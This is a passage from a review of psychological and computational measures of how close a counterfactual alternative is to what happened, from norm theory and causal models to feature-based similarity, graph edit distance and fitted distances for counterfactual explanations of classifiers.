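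For text, the measure therefore has to take the question into account. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive, and someone asks how it would have labelled the review if the reviewer had not praised the acting. The reviewer might have left the acting out, called it average or attacked it. By edit distance, the closest alternative would probably be the review with the praise deleted or a "not" inserted, whichever changes fewer words. A person would want to know about all three possibilities, and might think that a reviewer who had discussed the acting in every earlier review was more likely to call it average than to leave it out.

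## Minimal change as a small change to causes

When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change the same few facts that led up to it. They usually change something out of the ordinary, then work out what else would have followed. Building on this habit, some psychologists consider an alternative close if small changes to the causes could have produced it, even if the result looks very different.

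### Which facts people change

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, gave students a story about Mr Jones, a banker who dies on his way home when a truck driven by a drugged teenager hits his car at a junction. In one version, he left work at the usual time but drove along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his usual route but left early to do some chores. In both, he braked for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. The students had to complete a thought that his family might have had, beginning "If only". This is what they changed in their first answers:

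| Fact changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 33 | 8 |
| Time of leaving work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager being there | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 replaced what was unusual that day with what was normal. This pattern is clear even though the published counts add up to slightly more than the number of students, which was 62 in the group with the unusual route and 61 in the other.

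Nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. This change is the smallest by any physical measure, and a program searching for the nearest departure time that avoids the crash would return a similar one.

Kahneman and Tversky compare these changes to cross-country skiing. Restoring the normal state is like skiing downhill, and introducing something unusual is like climbing. Replacing one arbitrary value with another, such as a slightly different arrival time, is like moving along the flat, and the students never made this kind of change. The comparison implies that the distance from an exception to the norm is shorter than the distance from the norm to the exception. Raw edit distance and cosine distance are the same in both directions, so neither can represent this difference.

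The students also preferred to change facts about the person they were thinking about. In another version, the teenager had grabbed the keys after a quarrel with his father. When students answered on behalf of the teenager's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's family. So the alternative people imagine depends on whose point of view they take, as well as on what happened.

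Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, call a fact "mutable" if people readily imagine it being different, and suggest that an alternative seems close if people can reach it by changing only mutable facts. Effects seem to be more mutable than causes. When people saw a table in which one weightlifter's result didn't fit his body weight, 86% of those who corrected a single number changed the weight he had lifted rather than his body weight. Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015), in *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, report that people often change whatever was most under their control and rarely change the laws of nature.

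It is less clear whether people prefer to add something or take something away. Kahneman and Miller think it is usually easier to imagine not doing something you did than doing something you didn't. In their example, two investors each miss out on $1,200, one because he switched shares and the other because he decided not to. Of 138 people, 92% thought the one who switched would feel more regret. But in a card game, people asked to change one card to reverse the result usually strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. So the preference may depend on whether the change undoes an action or improves a performance.

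Some of these findings have held up better than others. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated three related experiments with 684 participants, after publishing their plans in advance. As in the original experiments, people expected a man to feel worse about being robbed by a hitchhiker if he almost never gave lifts, and worse about a car accident if he was on an unusual route. In the third experiment, a man was shot during a robbery. The original participants awarded him over $100,000 more in compensation if he was in a shop he rarely used. Kutscher and Feldman found no significant difference in compensation, although people still found the robbery more regrettable when he was in the shop he rarely used. Their results support the effect of exceptions on regret, but they did not repeat the experiment with Mr Jones or directly test which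 facts people change.

### Causal models and interventions

Norm theory helps to predict which fact people will change, but not what else would change with it. For that we need a causal model, a set of variables with rules saying how each depends on its causes. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, give an example in which cooking bacon can set off a smoke alarm, which disturbs the neighbours:

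- Someone cooks bacon on 90% of days.
- The alarm goes off if someone cooks bacon and the air currents carry the smoke to it, which they do 90% of the time.
- The neighbours are disturbed if the alarm goes off or if something else bothers them, which happens 10% of the time.

The background causes include the air currents and the unnamed factors that determine whether someone cooks and whether anything else bothers the neighbours. If we know the state of every background cause, we can work out everything else from the rules.

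Suppose someone cooked bacon today, the alarm went off and the neighbours were disturbed. What if the alarm had not gone off? The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers such questions by imagining an intervention that sets a variable to a new value from outside and cuts its connection to its usual causes. Here, somebody disables the alarm. The background causes stay the same, so the bacon still gets cooked, and the neighbours have a quiet day unless something else disturbs them. This is a precise form of minimal change because it alters only one variable and whatever depends on it.

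But people also reason back from an outcome to its causes, as in the example of the crown jewels and the sleeping cat. Psychologists call this backtracking. If a reliable smoke alarm had stayed silent, perhaps nobody would have cooked bacon. Pearl's method never gives this kind of answer because the intervention cuts the connection between the outcome and its causes.

### Letting the background causes vary

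Lucas and Kemp's "extended structural model" allows for backtracking by letting the background causes differ between the actual and the imagined situation. With probability *s*, which they call stability, a background cause keeps its actual value. Otherwise it takes a new value at random from its usual distribution, and the new value may happen to be the same as the old one. If *u* is the actual value and *u′* the imagined one, then

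$$P(u'\mid u)=s\,\mathbf{1}[u'=u]+(1-s)\,P(u')$$

where **1**[*u′* = *u*] is 1 if the two values are the same and 0 if they differ. With *s* = 1, every background cause stays as it was, as in Pearl's method. With *s* = 0, the imagined day has no more in common with today than any other day does.

Take *s* = 0.5 in the bacon example. Someone cooked today and the air currents carried the smoke, so each of these is true of the imagined day with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If somebody disabled the alarm, its silence tells us nothing about the bacon, and the probability that someone cooked stays at 0.95. But if we imagine simply noticing that the alarm is silent, then either nobody cooked or the smoke didn't reach it:

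$$P(\text{bacon}\mid\text{silent alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.05}{1-0.95^2}\approx0.49$$

If the alarm had not gone off, the bacon could therefore still be almost certain or only about as likely as not, depending on what we imagine kept the alarm silent.

The same formula can explain why people prefer to restore what is normal. Suppose Mr Jones takes his usual route nine days out of ten, and *s* is again 0.5. If he actually drove along the shore, the probability that he takes the usual route in the imagined case is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability of the reverse change is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The change towards the norm is nine times as likely, which fits the idea that the distance is shorter in that direction.

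The model explains other preferences less well. It could represent people's readiness to change controllable events by giving those events a lower stability (Lucas and Kemp's text says the reverse, apparently by mistake), but as they acknowledge, it doesn't explain why control matters. It also doesn't obviously explain why nobody imagined Mr Jones arriving two seconds earlier, since almost any new arrival time would have prevented the crash.

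Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments about hormones in mice, and analysed the answers of 64 people who had passed some simple checks. In one experiment, hormones A and B are unrelated, each is present in about one mouse in ten, and a particular mouse has both. People judged how likely the mouse would be to have B if A had been observed to be absent. Pearl's method gives a probability of 1, and ignoring what is known about this mouse gives 0.1. With *s* = 0.5, the extended model gives 0.55, and people's answers averaged 0.53. The match may only reflect a preference for the middle of the scale, because another group, who had not heard that the mouse had B, averaged 0.41 when the right answer was about 0.1. The average also rose from 0.53 to 0.72 when a special diet had removed A, although the model gives the same answer in both cases.

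Another experiment tests minimal change more directly. Either A or B is enough to produce hormone C, and nearly all mice have both A and B, but this mouse has none of the three. If C had been present, the smallest change would be to add A or B, but not both, so each should be present with probability 0.5. The extended model gives each about 0.65, because a mouse with both would be more normal. People rated each hormone significantly more likely to be present than absent, as the extended model predicts. They seem willing to make an extra change if the result is more normal, whereas Van Hoeck and colleagues describe counterfactual thought as making the fewest independent changes to what happened.

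Across all six experiments, the model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.95, with stability set to 0.53. A rival model by the psychologist Lance Rips, which allows only minimal changes, correlated at 0.70. On the data from Rips's earlier experiments, however, the two models did about equally well (0.86 and 0.85). So the evidence against minimal change comes mainly from cases that Lucas and Kemp designed so that the two models would make different predictions.

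Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students the same network of four hormones and asked each for 56 judgements. The extended model's predictions again correlated at about 0.95 with the average counterfactual judgements, but at only 0.64 on average with those of individual students. Stability varied widely between students, and a model that ignores what actually happened best fit about a fifth of them. A new model, in which people imagine a limited number of cases starting from the actual one, did as well as Lucas and Kemp's.

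### The yorgi and the berries

Similar causes usually produce similar results, so it is hard to tell whether people are comparing causes or results. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* separates the two in an experiment. Participants played scientists studying the yorgi, an imaginary animal that eats between one and ten berries a day. On half of all days, the yorgi has a certain enzyme in its blood and eats either very few berries or very many. On the other days, it eats a moderate number. Participants learned this pattern from records of 40 days.

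The researchers then described a new day on which the yorgi ate one berry and nobody tested it for the enzyme. They asked participants how many berries it would have eaten if it had eaten more than one. Participants used a slider for each number from two to ten to rate how much they agreed with that answer. Other questions started from five, six or ten berries.

People who only compare numbers should favour two or three berries, because these are closest to one. People who think about causes should infer that the yorgi probably had the enzyme, since it ate so little. If they keep the enzyme in the imagined day, they should expect the yorgi to eat either very little or a lot, and so find ten berries more plausible than five.

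A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the yorgi eats 1, 2, 9 or 10 berries with the enzyme and 4, 5, 6 or 7 without it, with equal chances within each set. Eating one berry proves that it had the enzyme. If the enzyme has a stability of 0.64, the yorgi has it on the imagined day with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Once we rule out one berry, as the question requires, the probability of 9 or 10 berries is about 52% and the probability of 2 is about 26%. If we ignored the actual day's evidence about the enzyme, the probability of 9 or 10 berries would be only 29%.

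The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the enzyme:

| Condition | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| Cause | The enzyme affects how much the yorgi eats |
| Effect | How much the yorgi eats affects the enzyme |
| No correlation | The enzyme and eating are unrelated |

The Effect condition is a useful control because its records showed the same pattern as those in the Cause condition. If people associated the enzyme with extreme numbers, they would answer alike in both conditions. The causal account predicts different answers, because eating comes first in the Effect condition, so people can imagine a different number of berries without thinking about the enzyme.

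The researchers recruited 294 people, excluded 26 who misunderstood the direction of cause and effect and 61 who had not learned the pattern well enough, and analysed the answers of the remaining 207. The results supported the causal account. In the Cause condition, people leaned towards extreme numbers when the yorgi had actually eaten one or ten berries, and moderate numbers when it had eaten five or six. This pattern was weak or absent in the other two conditions. Answers in the Cause condition differed significantly from those in either of the others, and there was no detectable difference between those two.

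People still generally found a number more plausible if it was nearer to what the yorgi had actually eaten, although this tendency was not statistically significant in the Effect condition.

An extended version of Lucas and Kemp's model correlated with the average ratings at 0.96. The researchers fitted two stabilities to these same ratings, so some agreement was expected, but versions without causal inference fitted clearly worse. The best-fitting stabilities were 0.64 for the enzyme and 0.09 for all other background causes combined. In the model's terms, people mostly kept the enzyme as it was and let nearly everything else vary.

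The researchers point out two limits. First, their model describes the overall pattern of answers, not how each person reached an answer. Individual ratings varied a good deal, and each person probably imagined only a few cases and guessed the rest. Second, they had to make assumptions about how participants pictured the causes, such as how the unmentioned ones affected the number of berries.

As in most of the switch experiments, participants judged what would have happened, not how large the change was.

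### What a causal measure would need for text

A causal measure for text would have to compare the situations two texts describe instead of their wording. It would need a causal model of the original situation, the likely state of its background causes, and an estimate of how stable each cause is. The distance to a second text could then depend on the probability of the changes that would make that text true.

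The paraphrase P reports the same event as the original hospital sentence, so its distance would be zero. The distance to R would depend on what caused the larger dose. The pharmacist may have misread the prescription, or the doctor may have prescribed more because the patient was sicker. The sentence doesn't give the cause, so the program would have to find it elsewhere or guess.

Such a measure could also explain why people sometimes edit more than is needed to change a classifier's label. In the review that called a film "pure trash", for example, people also changed the phrase "screwed up". In a causal model, the reviewer's opinion of the film could cause both phrases, so changing that one opinion would account for both edits.

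A causal measure could mislead someone debugging a classifier, though, because the causes of what a text describes differ from the causes of the classifier's answer. For example, a search for causally close alternatives might skip MiCE's edit to the rating in the warm film review, since a reviewer who enjoyed the film would be unlikely to rate it poorly.

Often the text doesn't include a causal model. We can't tell from "The patient missed her appointment" whether she forgot, felt too ill or couldn't afford the bus, and which alternatives are close depends on the reason. In other cases people disagree about the causes. Suppose a news report says that unemployment rose after the government raised the minimum wage. If we imagine that the government had left the wage alone, one economist would also lower unemployment, and another would leave it as it was. They would disagree about which rewritten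 report is closest to the original, and a measure could settle that only by assuming an answer to the economic question.

The differences in stability among Rehder and colleagues' students suggest that agreeing on a causal model would not remove every disagreement either. Causal models may also depend partly on the alternatives people imagine. Byrne (2026) argues in *Imaginative Thought* that imagining how things could have been different drives people's causal explanations, whereas the dominant view is that people apply causal models they already have. If Byrne is right, readers who imagine different alternatives to the same text may disagree about what caused the event, and researchers could not treat the causal model as a neutral starting point for measuring distance.

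The background causes are much easier to identify when a language model generates the text, because a program can record the random draws behind each word and hold them fixed.

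## Comparing cases by their features and meaning

To use a causal measure, we need to know why things happened, and texts often leave this out. It is easier to list what two cases share and where they differ, and many psychologists think people judge similarity in roughly this way. If so, edit distance and embedding distance may fail to match human judgements partly because they treat similarity as a distance.

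### The rules of a distance

A distance in the strict mathematical sense, called a metric, obeys three rules:

- **Minimality:** everything is at distance 0 from itself, and nothing is closer than that.
- **Symmetry:** *a* is as far from *b* as *b* is from *a*.
- **Triangle inequality:** going from *a* to *c* by way of *b* is never shorter than going directly.

Raw Levenshtein distance satisfies all three. One minus cosine similarity breaks the triangle inequality. If three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart.

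In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgements don't fit the rules of distance either. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky admitted that such examples do not refute the triangle inequality, because ratings have no natural zero and we can add the same amount to every dissimilarity. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

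His evidence against symmetry is stronger. He gave Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs in opposite orders, and gave significantly higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

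The asymmetry also appeared in an experiment without ratings. In it, 32 people saw two block letters flash one after the other and said whether they were the same. One letter was a standard they knew in advance. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained it, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

Later experiments found asymmetric ratings only under fairly narrow conditions, and Tversky himself thought symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

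### Common and distinctive features

Tversky's contrast model replaces points in a space with sets of features. Let *A* and *B* be the features of *a* and *b*, and let *f* measure how prominent a set of features is. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky assumed that someone judging how similar *a* is to *b* focuses on *a*, which makes α larger than β. If the question is how similar *a* and *b* are to each other, α and β are equal, so the similarity score is the same in both directions.

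Take the letters F and E, and count each stroke as a feature with a prominence of 1. They share three strokes, and E has one more. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

$$S(F,E)=3-0.8\times0-0.2\times1=2.8$$
$$S(E,F)=3-0.8\times1-0.2\times0=2.2$$

F is more similar to E than E is to F, because E's extra stroke counts for more when E is the letter in focus.

In a counterfactual explanation, people will probably focus on the changed version and use the original as the standard. If so, the contrast model implies that adding a detail makes the new version less similar than deleting an equally prominent one would. Tversky did not test this on edited texts. A symmetric distance could still rank the candidates in a search correctly, because the search measures them all from the same original and in the same direction. The asymmetry matters more for the test that feeds an editor its own output and counts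 any excess in the return edit as waste. If additions seem larger to people than deletions, the return edit can seem larger even when the editor has wasted nothing.

Simple feature counts can predict similarity ratings fairly well. In another of Tversky's experiments, 48 people rated the similarity of 12 vehicles, from sleds to airplanes, and 40 others listed each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of distinctive ones.

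The contrast model combines features once we have them, but choosing them is the harder problem. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, argues that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance or apart from a context. In the hospital example, whether R or P is closer to the original sentence depends on which features we list. If the features are the event, the giver, the recipient, the drug and the dose, P shares all five with the original and R shares four. If they are the sentence's eight distinct words, R shares seven and P shares four.

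### The reply from geometry

Psychologists who prefer distances can account for asymmetry by adding something to them. In Carol Krumhansl's distance-density model, which Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, set out to test, the dissimilarity of *x* to *y* is

$$d'(x,y)=d(x,y)+\alpha D(x)+\beta D(y)$$

where *d* is an ordinary distance and *D* measures how crowded the space is around each item. The idea is that people make finer distinctions where there are many similar things. Suppose *x* and *y* are 4 apart, with a density of 3 around *x* and 1 around *y*. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the dissimilarity is 5.6 from *x* to *y* and 4.8 from *y* to *x*.

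Krumhansl's evidence came from reanalysing older data, such as records of which Morse code signals people confused. In such data, crowding tends to correlate with other properties, including the number of shared features, so Corter manipulated it directly. In his first experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. They all saw the same nine ellipses, plus three near-copies of one of two targets. These near-copies should have made their target seem less similar to the rest, but the small difference went the other way and could easily have been chance. Crowding also had no detectable effect in two further rating experiments or in two where people judged whether items were the same. It had an effect only when people had to identify a single item. Corter concluded that crowding affects which answer people choose, not how similar things seem.

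Response bias could also explain the asymmetry, even if the distance itself is symmetric. People asked for a word that goes with "leopard" say "tiger" more often than the reverse, perhaps only because "tiger" comes to mind more easily. This explanation works best when people have to produce an answer. It is less convincing for Tversky's letters, where they could only answer "same" or "different".

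Attention provides a better reply, at least for the triangle inequality. Suppose we place the three countries on two scales:

| | Geography | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0 | 0 |
| Cuba | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 10 | 10 |

Jamaica and Cuba are 0 apart if we attend only to geography, and Cuba and Russia are 0 apart if we attend only to politics. Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart however we divide our attention between the two scales. Each comparison uses a proper distance, so we can still treat similarity as distance if we let the measure change with what we attend to. This fits De Brigard and colleagues' finding that people judge an imagined world less similar when they focus on the differences.

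### Graphs of who did what to whom

For text, abstract meaning representation (AMR) provides a ready-made list of features. A program called a parser converts a sentence into a graph, in which nodes stand for events, people and things, and labelled links show how they are related. For "The snake bites the tiger", a link called ARG0 joins the biting to the snake, which bites, and a link called ARG1 joins it to the tiger, which is bitten. The biting node's label, "bite-01", specifies one sense of the verb. Li and colleagues' *Sentence Smith* program edits these graphs, storing each link as a triple of two nodes and the relation between them. To negate a sentence, the program adds a link that marks negative polarity.

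A natural measure of the distance between two graphs is graph edit distance, the smallest number of nodes and links that we have to add, remove or relabel to turn one into the other. It corrects two faults of counting words. An active sentence and its passive version should have the same graph, so the distance between them is 0. Moving "before lunch" to the end of an instruction should also give a distance of 0.

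R and P are harder. These are simplified versions of their graphs:

| Part of the graph | Original | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | give | give | receive |
| ARG0 (who does it) | pharmacist | pharmacist | patient |
| ARG2 (the other party) | patient | patient | pharmacist |
| ARG1 (what changes hands) | drug | drug | medicine |
| Amount | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Unit | milligram | milligram | milligram |

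R takes one change. P takes four, because the verb and the noun for the drug have new labels, and the pharmacist and patient have swapped roles. Edit distance in words was 1 for R and 9 for P, so the graph narrows the gap, but R is still closer. The order reverses only if the program also treats "drug" and "medicine" as words that can mean the same thing, and giving and receiving as one event described from two sides. P then takes no changes, and R still takes one.

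Even so, a plain count would treat 6 mg, 50 mg and 5,000 mg as equally close to 5 mg. The graph shows which part of the event changed but not how much the change matters, so it works well for checking that an edit altered only one thing but poorly for telling a trivial change from a lethal one.

The distance also depends on the parser, whose mistakes would count as changes. Two people checked the output of *Sentence Smith* and found 34% to 45% of the sentences less fluent than the originals, depending on the checker and the collection. Parsing errors may explain some of this, but writing a sentence from an altered graph can also introduce errors. Neither checker judged how large a change was, so the check did not test whether the number of altered nodes and links matches how large people think a change is.

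### Edits to concepts

A hierarchy of concepts can supply some of the missing knowledge about which changes are large. Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, describe each image by a set of concepts and link these to a hierarchy such as WordNet, a database that records, among other things, that a cat is a kind of mammal. The cost of replacing one concept with another is the length of the shortest path between them. If cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals, then:

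- replacing a cat with a dog costs 2 (cat, mammal, dog)
- replacing a cat with an ant costs 4 (cat, mammal, animal, insect, ant)
- adding or deleting a cat costs 3, the number of steps from "cat" to the top of the hierarchy.

The distance between two images, *D*, is the cheapest set of edits that turns one set of concepts into the other. The search then favours steps that change the classifier's output a lot for little conceptual change. For images *a* and *b*, with classifier outputs *F*(*a*) and *F*(*b*), it scores a step by

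$$\sigma(a,b)=\frac{|F(a)-F(b)|}{D(a,b)}$$

These edits are easy to understand and can expose faults. Adding a child to one photograph changed the classifier's label from "bedroom" to "playhouse". Edits towards "computer room" often added people but never computers, and most of the images with that label showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories and had no computers. A pixel distance could hardly have produced either explanation. But the researchers left human evaluation to future work, and the method works only on images that a person or program has already annotated.

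A set of concepts also loses the relations between them. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, point out that a set can't distinguish one cyclist from dozens, or a rider wearing a helmet from a rider with a helmet elsewhere in the picture. They therefore use graphs of objects and relations, and weight the edits by WordNet paths. Computing the exact graph edit distance is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in all cases as the graphs grow. Instead, they train a neural network to place similar graphs near each other and retrieve the nearest image from another class.

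Two studies compared such methods with people's judgements, both using photographs of birds. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) asked 33 people which of two counterfactual birds was closer in meaning to the original, ignoring posture and background. One bird came from a concept-based search and the other from a method that compares regions of images using the classifier's internal workings. For one classifier, people chose the concept-based bird in 35% of cases and the other bird in 15%, and couldn't tell in half. For a second classifier, the figures were 24%, 14% and 63%. The study rightly asked about closeness rather than satisfaction, but the two birds were often very similar, and sometimes the same photograph, so the test could not separate the methods well.

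Dimitriou and colleagues asked engineering students to choose between counterfactual images. The students preferred images found with graphs to those found with sets of concepts in 49% of cases, and the reverse in 19%. They preferred the graph-based images to those from the region-based method in 48% of cases, and the reverse in 26%. In a second experiment, students studied examples and then sorted new birds into the classifier's two classes. They got 94% right after seeing images with their graphs, and 89% after seeing only the graphs and edits. In an earlier experiment with the region-based method, the reported accuracy was 82%.

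So descriptions of meaningful parts seem to help people learn what separates two classes. The result is weaker evidence that graph edit distance measures closeness as people do, because the neural network used to approximate that distance agreed with it on the nearest bird image only 19% of the time. The students were therefore mostly judging images that were not the nearest by graph edit distance. Dimitriou and colleagues also treat graph edit distance as the correct answer in their numerical tests, without examining whether it should be.

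The distances assigned to changes are questionable too. The path between two concepts is longer where the compilers of a hierarchy have divided a subject more finely, which has little to do with how different the things seem. If a hierarchy lists 5, 6 and 50 as kinds of number, changing 5 to 6 counts as much as changing 5 to 50. Dervakos and colleagues let users set the distances by hand, for example to rule out changing an old person into a young one. This is sensible, but the user then has to supply the judgement that the distance was meant to capture.

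The classifier also may not use the same concepts. If the nearest image of a domestic animal shows a bedroom where the original showed a forest, the proposed edit is to replace the forest with a bedroom. As Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show how the classifier would label the original animal in a bedroom. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tests such edits by having an image generator make them one at a time until the classifier's label changes. For two convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, the label changed in only 85% to 89% of cases. The researchers take this, and the many edits needed, as a sign that these networks do not use human concepts, though badly drawn edits could explain some of the failures. The researchers also asked volunteers to mark the step at which the label should have changed. This measures how much change people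 consider enough for a new label, not how large each edit seems to them.

### Whether an edit falls on the evidence

A different proposal ignores size and checks whether an edit changes the words that matter. Kalyvas and colleagues call their measure evidence-supported modification precision. It uses texts in which people have marked the words that support the correct label. A program aligns the original with the edited text and lists the insertions, deletions and replacements. Edits inside the marked passages count as true positives (TP) and all others as false positives (FP). The score is

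$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose someone has marked "5 mg" in the hospital sentence as the evidence that the record is safe. R makes one edit, inside the marked phrase, and scores 1. P makes nine edits, of which two or three fall on the dose depending on the alignment, so it scores 0.22 or 0.33. A pharmacist checking how the model responds to doses would want R ranked above P.

But the score doesn't measure the size of a change. Changing the dose to 5,000 mg also scores 1, and so would rewriting an entire 40-word marked passage. Changing the single word "patient" to "child" scores 0, although it could well make the dose unsafe. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore measure closeness separately.

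They tested ten language models on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. Each model edited texts to reverse its own answers. The table compares the smallest model in each of two families (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) with the largest (70 to 72 billion), averaged over three wordings of the request.

| Task and family | Precision, smallest | Precision, largest | Answers reversed, smallest | Answers reversed, largest |
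|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LLaMA | 0.33 | 0.50 | 4% | 89% |
| Reviews, Qwen | 0.30 | 0.59 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.51 | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen | 0.34 | 0.50 | 51% | 94% |

Larger models placed more of their edits on the evidence, but still only about half. An editor that changes words at random will also hit some of the marked ones, so even a poor editor can score above zero. The smallest LLaMA model reversed hardly any of its verdicts on reviews and still scored 0.33. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.78 with precision and 0.32 with closeness by edit distance, so better-placed edits were not simply smaller ones.

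Higher precision did not always mean a better explanation. In one version of the request, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only some of those words. This version gave the highest precision in 15 of 20 comparisons. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised precision on reviews from 0.43 to 0.60 and made the edits smaller, but the share of edits that reversed the model's verdict fell from 92% to 82%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such a request can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful to the model.

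The measure uses human judgements about which words support a label. Nobody rated the edits themselves, and the researchers accept that their scores may not capture whether people find an explanation understandable or useful. The measure also rests on the assumption that the model ought to rely on the same words as people. If annotators had marked only the praise in the warm film review, MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 would score 0, even though it showed exactly what had influenced the classifier.

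## Distances fitted to data, to shared randomness and to people's choices

Some researchers estimate the size of a change from evidence instead of taking distances from a concept hierarchy or setting them by hand. They have used the way features vary together in real data, the random draws behind a generated text, and people's choices between alternatives.

### Treating both cases as draws from the data

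In a search that uses squared distance, a step of a given length counts the same in every direction. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a linear model, the search behaves as if counterfactuals followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, spread evenly in all directions around the original, and picks the most probable one given the output we want. This assumed distribution does not depend on the data, so the search can end where no real case exists, as with the law student's grade average of 8.4.

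Williams and colleagues instead treat the original *x* and the counterfactual *x′* as two related draws from the same population. Let μ be the average case and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\x'\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu\\\mu\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma&\alpha\Sigma\\\alpha\Sigma&\Sigma\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

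where α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the two draws are related. At 1 the counterfactual is the original, and at 0 it could be anyone in the population. Once we know *x*, the standard rules for Gaussians give *x′* a mean of *c* = (1 − α)μ + α*x* and a covariance of (1 − α²)Σ. Taking the negative logarithm of that distribution, and dropping the constants, leaves a squared distance:

$$d^2=(x'-c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x'-c)$$

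The centre *c* lies on the line between the original and the average case. Suppose the average income is £40,000 and α is 0.8. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the centre is £32,000, so raising her income to £40,000 is a change of £8,000 from the centre. For an applicant who earns £40,000, the centre is also £40,000, so lowering her income to £30,000 is a change of £10,000. Changes towards the norm are therefore shorter, as in Kahneman and Tversky's comparison with skiing. Lucas and Kemp's model has the same property, because its imagined values also average (1 − α)μ + α*x* when the stability is α. Oddly, the £30,000 applicant's own income is £2,000 from the centre, so she is not at distance 0 from herself.

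The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a change larger if it breaks a pattern in the data. Suppose we rescale income and education so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For an average applicant, three possible changes compare as follows:

| Change | Ordinary squared distance | Fitted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Income and education both up by 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
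| Income up by 1, education down by 1 | 2 | 10 |

Changing both features together now counts as a smaller change than raising income alone. People did something similar with the film review, changing "screwed up" along with the insults to keep the text consistent.

Williams and colleagues tested their distance in four existing search methods, each on four datasets. In all 16 comparisons, a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data had the desired label more often with their distance than with the usual one. The improvement was sometimes small in absolute terms. For Wachter and colleagues' method on an income dataset, the share of neighbours with the desired label rose from 6% to 12%.

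The fitted distance can also encourage pointless changes, which is awkward for a measure of minimal change. On home-equity loan data, Wachter and colleagues' method changed 6.9 features unnecessarily with the fitted distance, up from 1.8 without it. The direction in which these data varied most was of little use to the classifier, so the search made many small changes in other directions. The same could easily happen wherever the main patterns in the data have little to do with the decision.

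For text, we would need a distribution over texts. Williams and colleagues suggest fitting the Gaussian to a generative model's internal representation of complex data such as images, and the same might work for sentences. A distance fitted to hospital records could then place R far from the original sentence if 50 mg is a rare dose. But if pharmacists often made that mistake, the records would contain many such doses and the overdose would count as a small change, however dangerous it was.

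### A survey on closer and more distant explanations

Williams and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two explanations they found more "satisfying". The explanations came from the new method, DiCE (which looks for close counterfactuals) and FACE (which picks real cases from the data, even if they are far away). Each worker made 12 comparisons about one topic. The table shows the clearest preference for each topic and the probability of a split at least that uneven if workers had no preference.

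| Topic | Comparisons | Clearest preference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 430 | New method over FACE | 0.062 |
| Income | 573 | FACE over DiCE | 0.084 |
| Lung cancer | 481 | DiCE over FACE | 0.014 |

Only the lung cancer result was statistically significant, and for it workers preferred the method that makes the smallest changes. Williams and colleagues still report a preference for distant counterfactuals, based largely on the reasons workers gave. For credit, 28 answers praised an explanation for having more detail and 2 for having fewer changes. For income, the counts were at least 40 and 8. One worker rejected an explanation because it had "too few changes" to raise someone's income above $50,000.

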